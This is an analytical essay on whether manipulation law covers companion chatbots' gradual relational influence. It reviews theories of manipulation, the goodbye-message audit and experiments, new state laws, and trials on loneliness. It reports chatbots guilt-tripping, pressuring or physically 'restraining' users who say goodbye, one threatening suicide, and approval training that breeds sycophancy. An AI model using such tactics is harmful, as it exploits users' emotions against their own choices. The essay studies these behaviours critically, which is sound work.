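# Whether manipulation law can reach the gradual, relationship-based influence of chatbots

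## What relational influence is and what a manipulation rule needs

A companion chatbot is a program that a company designs or markets as a friend, partner or confidant. Well-known examples are Replika, which offers users an artificial friend, and Character.AI, where people talk with invented personas. People also confide in general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys that found 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice.

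Talking to a chatbot for weeks can change what a person feels, believes and does, even if no single message stands out. Relational influence works through an apparent relationship built up over many conversations, rather than through one message or offer. Lawmakers wrote most rules against manipulation for other problems, such as misleading advertisements and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Every rule has a trigger, which is a fact that someone must show before the rule applies. The usual triggers are a distorted decision or a harm that can be dated, and it is unclear whether a friendship that develops slowly with a chatbot can meet either.

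Friendship with a chatbot is not clearly a bad thing. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) note in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* that most of the interactions researchers have documented were harmless, and that some users credit a chatbot with easing their loneliness. A rule that covered every warm reply would also cover these harmless and helpful interactions.

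### How a chatbot comes to sound like a friend

People readily treat even simple programs as social partners. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple scripted rules. His secretary had watched him build it, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, describe the "ELIZA effect", in which users attribute emotion and empathy to a program even when they know what it is. They add that knowing can make some people, especially those who are socially anxious, trust the program more and tell it more about themselves. A label reading "this is an AI" may therefore do little to weaken a user's attachment.

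Current chatbots appear to have feelings mostly because of the language they produce. A large language model writes by predicting the next word from a large body of human writing, and the likely reply to a message about a miserable day is a kind one. Teo and colleagues call this emulated empathy and stress that no engineer has to program it. Companies add to the impression by giving chatbots pauses and breaths, or a backstory, and by advertising them as caring. Replika's website, for example, has offered "an AI friend that really cares".

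The habit of agreeing comes instead from how developers train models. They have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model towards the answers people liked, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People like reassurance, so this method encourages agreement. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system trained this way probably has an incentive, unless something constrains it, to win approval by any means that works, including manipulative ones that nobody designed. Users supply much of this feedback, and Teo and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to hold the developer solely responsible for the result. That seems only partly right, since the developer chose to train on approval.

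Memory and constant availability are closer to ordinary product decisions. A company builds the store of past conversations and decides what the model can draw on. It could also cap the hours of use, but it usually has commercial reasons not to. The Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) lists availability, perfect recall and emotional mimicry among the traits that make companions comforting but also encourage dependence. Teo and colleagues warn against regulating human-likeness alone because no human friend is always available or remembers every remark.

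What turns a run of pleasant chats into something a user would call a relationship? Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, borrow three features from the psychology of human relationships:

- interdependence, where what each party does affects how things go for the other;
- irreplaceability, where the relationship would lose its character with a different partner;
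- continuity, where past exchanges shape later ones.

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations gives the relationship continuity. As it learns more about a user, it becomes harder to replace with another chatbot. Its replies adapt to her and she adapts to them, which creates a sense of interdependence. In Kirk and colleagues' view, what matters is how the user perceives the relationship, and whether the machine feels anything is largely irrelevant.

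A company chooses the chatbot's persona, memory, hours, training signal and advertising, but not its individual replies, and it may not have chosen the bond. Teo and colleagues cite an MIT study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, in which companionship mostly grew by accident out of other uses. This mix of choice and accident makes it hard to establish legally who did what on purpose.

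### An invented case: the example user

The example user is an invented, lonely adult who subscribes to a companion chatbot and knows that it is software. Over ten weeks she talks with it most evenings. When she returns after a day away, she gets a message that it missed her. Its messages also bring up fears she mentioned weeks earlier and ask how she is coping. When she complains about a friend, the replies gently suggest that the friend may not really listen. In week eight she renews her yearly subscription, and by week ten she has left a club she used to attend every week.

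No message was false or threatening. A strict reader might object to "I missed you", but the app promises that kind of talk. Almost any content filter would pass the messages if it checked them one at a time.

Real conversations show a somewhat similar pattern. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role-play. They looked for behaviours relevant to overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the chatbot's judgement. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' turns, so these behaviours were common across conversations but infrequent within them. Signs of harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations. The researchers distinguish between relying on a chatbot for comfort, relying on it compulsively or exclusively, and coming to harm, none of which proves the next.

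Among the 63 donors whose files carried usable dates, the median history covered about a tenth of a day. Some ran for months, but the typical one was a single sitting, so the data provide little evidence about a chatbot's influence in the eighth week of use.

Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for emotional needs, where the user finds the reliance hard to reduce and it displaces other support or does harm. Cumulative harm is harm that builds up over many interactions, even if none is harmful alone. *HRGuard* (2026) describes a safety filter for relationship conversations, designed to address the concern that checks on single turns can miss harm that emerges through gradual escalation. Its test dialogues are five turns long, while the example user's would run to thousands of turns.

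### Manipulation, persuasion, coercion

Whether anyone has manipulated her depends largely on the definition, and philosophers have not agreed on one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), gives a workable one. It distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons a person can examine and reject, and from coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's options. Manipulation leaves the options in place but bypasses or degrades the person's ability to reason about them.

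The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories of manipulation into three families, and applying each to the example user gives a different result.

On one view, manipulation bypasses reason, usually because it is hidden. Carroll and colleagues lean towards this view, treating a person who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it as persuaded rather than manipulated. The example user knows that she is talking to a machine and wants it to be friendly. She probably does not know that training favoured replies people like, or that the doubts about her friend may be a by-product of that training. Carroll and colleagues admit they cannot say, in general, how much a person must be unaware of before the influence counts as covert. The encyclopedia raises another difficulty, which is that most people call nagging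 and guilt trips manipulation even though they are hardly hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says only that manipulation "often" operates covertly, which is probably the safer claim.

A second family of theories treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that does not fit the situation. This view fits the example user best. Her guilt about leaving a program alone for a day, or her sense that it understands her in a way her friend does not, could count as faulty even though nobody lied to her. But people also weep at novels, so anyone applying this view would have to explain why her feelings are mistaken when a reader's are not.

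The third family is pressure short of force, the sulk or the threat to withdraw affection. There is little of that in her case.

Lawmakers don't have to wait for philosophers to agree on a definition of manipulation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom the encyclopedia discusses, argues that a legal right against manipulation needs only an approximate definition that picks out the forms worth regulating. The choice of definition still matters, because a rule drafted around hidden techniques leaves out influence that a user can see and has asked for.

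### Whose intent?

Many definitions also require that the manipulator intended to manipulate, and intent is hard to locate in a language model. Carroll and colleagues propose that a system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. Under the formal tests they review, intent depends on whether an action served the system's goals, given how it represents the world. In a language model, both the goals and the representation are encoded in the network, and there is no agreed method for extracting them.

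One can look for intent in the people instead. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, lists several places where it might lie: the designer, the product's stated purpose, the user, or effects that somebody should have foreseen. Replika's app-store text told customers that they could "form an actual emotional connection", so the company directly intended friendship. Krook also borrows Jeremy Bentham's example of a hunter who shoots at a deer knowing that he will probably hit the king, and so indirectly intends the king's death. By the same reasoning, a company that sets out to create friendships may indirectly intend the long hours of use that follow.

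That argument partly works for the example user. Attachment plausibly helped produce the renewal, which the company wanted. The argument is weaker for the loss of the club, which earns the company nothing directly, though it may give the user a free evening a week for more chatting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts of manipulation that require less intent. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that a manipulator may want a result and be reckless about how she gets it. Michael Klenk, also a philosopher, defines manipulation as influence exerted without regard to whether it shows the other person any reasons. On that account, the question for a company is whether it took care, which is more familiar to prove in court than a motive.

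### The parts of a manipulation rule

Legal rules against manipulation differ in wording, but most share the same few elements. The table compares each one with the example user's case.

| Part | What someone has to show | The example user |
|---|---|---|
| A practice | The company used an identifiable design, technique or kind of message | Memory, a persona and a great many friendly replies, none objectionable alone |
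| An effect on a decision | She did something she would not otherwise have done | The renewal has a date and a price; leaving the club has neither a seller nor a price |
| A harm | She lost money, health or something else the rule protects, often above a threshold | A year's fee, and company she used to have |
| A causal link | The practice produced the decision or the harm | She was lonely already, and people leave clubs for many reasons |
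| Intent (some rules) | The company meant the effect, or should have foreseen it | It meant her to feel attached |
| A listed vulnerability (some rules) | She belongs to a protected group, such as children | She is an adult, and loneliness is seldom on the list |

Lawyers call the effect on a decision "material distortion" when the person's ability to decide is so impaired that they do something they would not otherwise have done.

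A drafter can focus a manipulation rule on the practice or on its outcome. Akbulut and colleagues make a similar distinction between process harm and outcome harm. They say manipulation always causes process harm, because it fails to respect a person's reasoning, but may or may not cause outcome harm. They observe that the EU's AI Act defines manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes. In their experiments, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds, so each is poor evidence of the other.

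The causal link is probably the hardest part to establish. To say that the chatbot changed the example user, one needs some idea of how she would have been without it, and people change anyway. Carroll and colleagues discuss attempts to estimate such "natural shifts" for recommender systems and conclude that the choice of baseline involves hidden judgements about which changes are good. Kirk and colleagues add that if her preferences formed partly within the relationship, there is no pre-existing set of preferences to measure as "what she would otherwise have wanted".

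Causation may be hard to prove even when a user dies. In 2023 a Belgian man took his own life after six weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot, and his widow said he would still be alive without it. Krook regards the case as almost a textbook example of AI manipulation, but doubts that anyone could attribute the death to the chatbot alone, because the man was already in despair. Causation may be even harder to prove for the example user, because her losses are far smaller and her other reasons more ordinary.

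### The mismatch argument

Teo and colleagues argue that these difficulties all arise because existing legal categories do not fit what companion chatbots do, either in kind or in timing.

The first mismatch in kind concerns intention. Rules on dark patterns, which are design choices that use deception or pressure to steer users towards what benefits the company, assume that somebody set out to gain an advantage. Training can lead a chatbot to have the same effect without anyone intending it. The law also focuses on decisions. A test built around impaired choice treats the user as someone concluding a transaction, and barely covers feelings that grew through interaction and only later affected her actions. Teo and colleagues also distinguish influencing a person's thoughts, which experiments have shown language models can do, from distorting her behaviour, for which nobody has set a clear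 threshold.

The law copes well with "one-shot" harms, where the damage crosses a defined line and can be traced to a cause. Dependence on a chatbot builds gradually, so by the time anyone notices it, no particular message is to blame. It also varies so much from person to person that a company can say it did not foresee it.

Vulnerability raises the same problem of timing. The law protects people by group, capacity or context, and each approach requires the drafter to know the weakness in advance. Teo and colleagues describe emergent vulnerability, a weakness that the interaction creates. Some Replika users, for instance, came to feel that they had to look after the chatbot's needs, which harmed their own well-being. The example user was already lonely when she started, but in week one she had not yet confided all her fears to a chatbot that she would lose if she stopped paying. When the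 renewal notice arrives in week eight, she is in a weaker position because of the product.

The part of the argument about intention is the easiest to resist, because many rules don't require intention and accept foreseeability or carelessness instead. Attachment to companion chatbots has now been publicly documented for long enough that a company would struggle to call it unforeseeable. Slowness alone does not rule out liability either, since courts have compensated workers for lung disease that took decades of dust exposure to develop. But doctors can diagnose lung disease and know what dust does, whereas leaving a club is not a diagnosable injury, and the long-term evidence on chatbots is still thin. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes that point about adolescents in particular, and calls for studies that can separate a chatbot's effects from the user's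 existing circumstances. Teo and colleagues themselves concede that companion AI lacks a theory of harm, and call for one.

The focus on decisions is a harder obstacle than timing because it limits what the statute covers. If a statute applies only to distorted choices, it does not cover the example user, however much evidence there is about her feelings, unless those feelings led to a choice the statute recognises. The problem with timing is more often one of proof. The wording may allow for harm that accumulates, but a claimant may still be unable to show it.

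Any rule therefore raises two questions. The first is what triggers it, and whether gradual influence of the kind the example user met is enough. The second is what she or a regulator can prove once the rule is triggered, and what remedy follows. She might recover her yearly fee on evidence that would not establish why she left the club. A regulator might not need her story if it can order the company to change how the chatbot works, though it would probably need the company's own records to know what to change.

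## Goodbye messages in companion apps

The example user's goodbyes have clear dates, unlike most of what happens to her over the ten weeks. When she types that she is off to bed, she has announced a decision, and the chatbot's next message can let her go or try to keep her. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School studied this moment with Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp. He told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that they chose it because a goodbye shows very clearly that the user wants to leave.

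According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), between 11% and 20% of users explicitly said goodbye to the app, depending on the dataset, and on some apps more than half did after longer conversations. A company that earns money from the time users spend on its app therefore often gets advance notice that a user is about to leave.

### The audit

De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 replies to farewells from six apps, 200 from each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges of small talk, and then a script sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers used a new account or a fresh conversation each time, so the replies show how the apps respond by default to a user with almost no chat history.

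Two coders found at least one manipulative tactic in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, an app designed for mental wellness. The 37.4% average quoted in most reports excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to about 31%.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
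|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | An offer to show the user a selfie taken that day | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | The chatbot grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

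The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. The most common tactic is also one of the mildest, and many people say "leaving already?" to a guest without meaning to manipulate them.

Flourish shows that a company can build a chatbot that lets people leave. It is less clear why the other apps behave differently. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers asked for these replies, whether training for engagement produced them, or whether they are a by-product of fine-tuning. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so some possessive replies may reflect how somebody wrote the character.

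### The experiments

The researchers then tested whether such messages work on people. In their summary, they mention four preregistered experiments, for which they fixed the analysis plan in advance. In three of them, they randomly assigned human participants to different messages. They count the audit as the first study in their numbering.

In the main experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a GPT-4 chatbot designed to sound like a companion app. The software then had them send a stock farewell. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages copied from the audit, and participants could leave at once through a prominent button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. All five manipulative messages kept people chatting longer than the neutral goodbye did. The Harvard Gazette reports that all six tactics prolonged the chat, but the experiment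 did not test the sixth, ignoring the goodbye.

A second experiment, with 1,160 adults, varied the length of the chat before the goodbye. It used only the neutral reply and the fear-of-missing-out message, "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The message worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15.

The last experiment examined the risks to the company. Its 1,137 participants read a goodbye and one of the six replies, attributed to an invented app. They then rated on 100-point scales how likely they would be to stop using the app, whether they would warn others, and whether the company was liable or deserved to be sued. In the table, time and messages come from the main experiment, and the two ratings come from this one.

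| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Would quit the app | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 17 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 17 |
| Coercive restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 37 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 20 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 31 |

This research's headline figure, a 14-fold rise in engagement, measures the increase in messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply. It is so large partly because people send almost no messages after a polite goodbye. The same reply extended conversations by about 82 seconds.

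### Why people stayed

Neither enjoyment nor guilt seems to explain the extra chat. Participants in the main experiment rated how curious, angry, guilty or entertained the final message had made them feel, and the researchers estimated how much of the effect each feeling explained. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out message. Anger was associated with more messages and more words under all five tactics, but not with more time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort.

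The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, so much of the measured engagement was people saying goodbye again. About 43% of participants answered politely, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough" while still trying to leave. Only 15% objected, with remarks such as "Are you threatening me?"

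The researchers assigned the messages at random, so the messages almost certainly caused the longer chats. The evidence that curiosity or anger played a part is weaker, because the researchers did not assign those feelings at random and participants reported them after the conversation had ended.

Backlash depended heavily on the tactic. Pleading and grabbing made people want to quit the app, warn others and hold the company responsible. The fear-of-missing-out message kept people in the chat longest, but raised none of these ratings above the neutral reply. When asked directly, participants in De Freitas's study rated that message as more manipulative than the neutral one. This seems to differ slightly from his comment to Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. People may notice the manipulation but not mind it much.

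Noticing the manipulation may still help people resist it. The abstract in Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a more recent summary of the research, gives the audit result as "over one-third" and adds that curiosity does less to keep people talking when they perceive manipulative intent. Even so, a company that watches its cancellations has reason to drop the clingy messages and keep the ones that provoke curiosity. A regulator that waits for complaints would mostly receive complaints about the clingy ones.

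### Why this is the easiest case for a manipulation rule

Unlike most relational influence, a goodbye message is a single reply that the company can log and an outsider can provoke. De Freitas and colleagues ran their audit without needing any company's internal records, and a regulator could repeat it. *CompanionSafe*, a 2026 safety test for companion chatbots, already includes an item on pressing users to continue after they have said they want to stop.

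The user's decision to leave also happens at a known moment. She said she was leaving and then stayed, so nobody has to infer what she wanted from her mood over several weeks. Causation is hard to prove elsewhere because there is no clear baseline, but here a control group can show how long similar people stay when the chatbot just says goodbye. This evidence helps a regulator more than an individual claimant, because an average across a thousand people does not prove why one particular user stayed.

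A regulator would also not have to show that users were children or unusually lonely, because the messages worked on ordinary adults within minutes. Intent remains uncertain, but a company that has read the audit would find it hard to argue that the effect was unforeseeable.

Washington and Oregon have passed laws that restrict how companion chatbots respond when users try to leave. Both laws passed in March 2026 and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* summarises Washington's list of manipulative techniques, which includes simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a chat or delete an account. Oregon bars messages that simulate emotional distress when a minor wants to stop. Neither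 provision would help the example user, because both protect minors. Washington's also applies only if the operator knows the user's age, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

The wording also covers some tactics better than others. "I exist solely for you" clearly simulates distress, but "I want to say one more thing," the most effective message in the experiments, does not. Washington's separate ban on discouraging breaks might cover that message, though this would have to be argued. The draft of China's rules that Carnegie Endowment (2026) described avoided the difficulty by requiring emotional companionship services to stop as soon as a user asks, so nobody would have to decide which emotion a message exploited.

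### Whether a few more minutes is an injury

Suppose the example user says goodnight fifty times in ten weeks and gets the most effective message every time. If the effect stays constant, she spends about 70 extra minutes with the chatbot, or closer to 20 if she gets the pleading message instead. She pays a flat yearly fee, so the extra time costs her no money, and a court seems unlikely to award her much for it.

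The US unfairness test requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The experiments help with the benefits requirement, since people did not stay because they were enjoying themselves, but they help less with the other two. The injury seems avoidable because participants had a button that ended the conversation and real users can close the app. US regulators accept that a small harm to a great many people can be substantial, which matters for apps with millions of users, but someone would still have to explain why a minute of unwanted chat is a harm rather than an annoyance. Under EU consumer law, it is unclear whether staying in a chat counts as the kind of decision the law protects.

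The public also seems unsure. Even for the chatbot that grabs the user's arm, participants gave an average rating of 37 out of 100 for whether the company deserved to be sued. They rated the company's liability at 76, but they gave 58 to a company whose chatbot had only replied "Okay. That's all for now", so the liability scale probably measured something other than their view of goodbye messages.

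The case for injury is stronger when a plea stops a user from leaving for good than when it delays bedtime by a few minutes, because a user who doesn't cancel a subscription pays a year's fee and continues the relationship. None of the experiments tested cancellation.

### What the experiments leave out

Participants had known the chatbot, Jessie, for 15 minutes at most, they were being paid, and the software told them when to say goodbye. The hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, which shows that it doesn't need a relationship to work, but we can infer very little from this about what happens in the eighth week of a relationship. The researchers expected guilt to play no part in such a short acquaintance, and they say that much longer or more intimate conversations could strengthen the tactics that rely on it.

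Interviews with people in long relationships suggest that it might. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, mostly for several months or longer, and 13 of them agreed to share parts of their chat histories. One woman decided to delete Replika after her exams, and the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". Another tried to end a relationship with a character on Character.AI, which answered that it would kill itself if she left. A user had based that character on a mentally ill figure from a book, so the threat may have come more from the role than from any company's wish to keep her. Leaving a partner who threatens suicide is a much more serious matter than spending an extra 82 seconds with Jessie, but 16 volunteers recruited online cannot show how common such experiences are.

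The same interviews show that much of what keeps users talking happens before they try to leave. Participants described chatbots that ended every turn with a question, leaving no natural stopping point. When one student mentioned that he was tired of studying, his chatbot asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Ordinary affection may also keep people talking. In the chat logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), messages expressing romantic interest were associated with conversations that continued more than twice as long. This correlation doesn't establish that affection prolongs conversations, because people who are enjoying a conversation may both flirt more and stay longer. But a company that had to remove its goodbye messages could still use questions and affection earlier in the conversation to keep users talking.

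For the example user, a ban on manipulative goodbyes would change little. The message that the chatbot missed her arrives when she comes back, not when she leaves. The reminders of her fears and the doubts about her friend come in the middle of conversations, and she gives up her club outside the app. The ban could have mattered to her renewal in week eight if she had tried to cancel and the chatbot had talked her out of it, but she never tried to cancel.

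## Trials that followed chatbot users for weeks

The goodbye experiments ended within minutes, but the example user changes over ten weeks. Since 2025, several research teams have followed chatbot users for periods of two weeks to a year to see whether they become lonelier, more attached to the chatbot or less likely to spend time with other people.

In a randomized trial, people are assigned a chatbot at random, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the chatbot. When people choose how much to chat, the heaviest users may have been lonelier to begin with. Some of the best-known findings from randomized trials are about how much people chose to chat, so they are correlations.

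### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a type of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of topic (a daily personal prompt, a daily non-personal prompt or anything the participant liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

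According to the revised abstract, the assigned conditions made no significant difference to these outcomes. The March 2025 version reported small differences, such as less dependence with voice than with text, after adjusting for how long people chatted. That adjustment is questionable because the assigned condition affected how long they chatted. People assigned the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and those assigned text averaged 4.4, so comparing only people who chatted equally long partly undoes the randomization.

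Daily use averaged 5.3 minutes but ranged from one minute to almost 28. The clearest pattern was that participants who chatted longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores. The link was strongest for dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale. But participants chose how long to chat, and someone having a bad month might both chat more and see friends less.

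The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants overall became slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable, and Fang and colleagues say holidays or the season could explain both changes.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another result from the same trial. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The shift was smaller with open-ended topics and negligible with non-personal ones. Because the topics were assigned at random, this result is better evidence of causation than the correlation with heavy use. However, participants only stated a preference and may not act on it.

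OpenAI also examined ordinary ChatGPT use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional content and surveyed 4,076 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The heaviest users of voice mode were slightly more likely than other voice users to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. This analysis describes who uses ChatGPT emotionally but cannot show how that use affected them. It is still relevant to foreseeability because OpenAI employees co-wrote both papers, so the company has known since early 2025 that heavy use and dependence go together.

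### Varying how far a chatbot seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial most relevant to relational influence, which changed little about the chatbot except its manner. The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it writes, to push the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B towards humour, simulated emotion, talk about itself and expressions of interest in the user. They set the vector's strength with a multiplier. At +1 the model's replies strongly encouraged a relationship, at 0 they were as usual, and at −1 they were cold and formal.

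The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five strengths. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed emotional matters or UK politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

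Compared with the relationship-avoiding versions, the relationship-seeking ones raised participants' sense of being understood by 10.3 points on a 100-point scale. Separation distress, meaning sadness when conversations ended, was 6.0 points higher, and the intention to seek AI companionship in future was 5.8 points higher. Participants also placed the chatbot 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend.

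Some effects grew over the month, but the chatbot's appeal faded.

| Difference between groups, in points out of 100 | Start of the month | End of the month |
|---|---|---|
| How much more engaging people found a relationship-seeking model than a relationship-avoiding one | 11 | 4 |
| How much more people relied on the model after emotional topics than after politics | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| How much more comfortable they felt disclosing personal information after emotional topics | 4.2 | 9.3 |

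Participants' separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking ones, while their sense of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that researchers also study in addiction. But distress rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so the increase may partly reflect an ordinary dislike of endings.

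Repetition seems to matter. People who had talked only once with a relationship-seeking model were no more interested in AI companionship a month later than people who had talked once with a cold one. Participants who had talked with a model for a month were also more likely to say an optional goodbye to it than those who had talked once. This second comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

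Participants clearly noticed when the model remembered them, but this had surprisingly little effect on their attachment or enjoyment. The trial therefore gives little support to Shi and colleagues' proposal that regulators cap memory across emotionally supportive conversations. Memory might still matter more over longer relationships, or when a chatbot brings up old fears, as the example user's chatbot does.

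The extra attachment came with no measurable health benefit. Relationship-seeking made no discernible difference to emotional health or to social health, which covered loneliness and social ties. People assigned emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which is very small compared with how widely people's scores are spread.

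### Trials with a group that did not chat

Comparing two chatbots cannot show whether someone would be better off without either. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, tested this by asking half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The chatting group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the sample at 12,365 and reports that participants found their conversations pleasant.

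This is strong evidence that the instruction to chat had an effect, though not that the effect was large. The researchers registered the trial as *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026) and planned a sample large enough to detect a difference as small as 0.06 standard deviations. The control group had no daily task, and thinking about personal problems every day might lower some people's mood even if they wrote in a notebook. Fréget himself suggested to Osmonbekov that the conversations might prolong rumination.

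A smaller Canadian trial did include a writing task. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI friend or write one sentence in a journal each day for two weeks. Only texting another student reduced loneliness, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot improved students' mood more than journaling did but did not change their loneliness.

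Companion apps have also produced null results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared chatting daily with Replika to playing daily word games over three weeks, and found no significant effect on social health or relationships. With 183 participants, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the French trial could detect.

The newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness (a coefficient of −0.10) and led participants to see more people in person and spend more time socializing. The reduction in loneliness was still present two weeks after they resumed using AI.

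That result complicates the case for a rule about relationships. More than four fifths of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, and some said that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would normally give to a chatbot. If AI makes people lonelier because they ask colleagues for help less often, a ban on manipulative affection would not prevent that.

### Evidence that companions help

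Julian De Freitas, who led the goodbye study, also co-wrote *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which contains some of the best evidence of benefit. In one experiment, participants rated their loneliness before and after 15 minutes with a warm companion chatbot, a helpful assistant chatbot that offered no emotional responses, or a limited chatbot that could only do things like arithmetic and grammar. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the limited chatbot had no effect, the assistant reduced loneliness a little, and the companion reduced it most, about as much as talking to another person. In another study, people who chatted with the companion for 15 minutes a day felt less lonely over a week.

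The companion's warmth plausibly did some good, and a regulator who removed it would also remove that benefit. One session of relief may matter a great deal to someone who is awake and miserable at night.

Other research points to a benefit. PsyPost describes a study which found that Replika can alleviate loneliness. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Lonely people often become less lonely without help, so a result like that needs a comparison group to be convincing. Elizabeth Dunn, who was senior author on the Canadian trial, told UBC that students have many other chances to meet people, but that chatbot companions might be valuable for isolated groups such as elderly people.

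### Why short and long studies can disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A rating taken just after a chat captures immediate relief, while one taken at the end of a month also reflects time the person spent alone. Kirk and colleagues measured both immediate and longer-term effects in the same people. Relationship-seeking models improved mood after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones did, but this advantage shrank over the month and did not lead to better health.

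A trial's result depends as much on what the chatbot is compared with as on how long the trial lasts. A companion chatbot looks good compared with a program that only does arithmetic, and less good compared with another student. Length matters because fifteen minutes in a laboratory won't displace a friendship, while an hour with a chatbot every evening may take up time a person would have spent talking with a friend.

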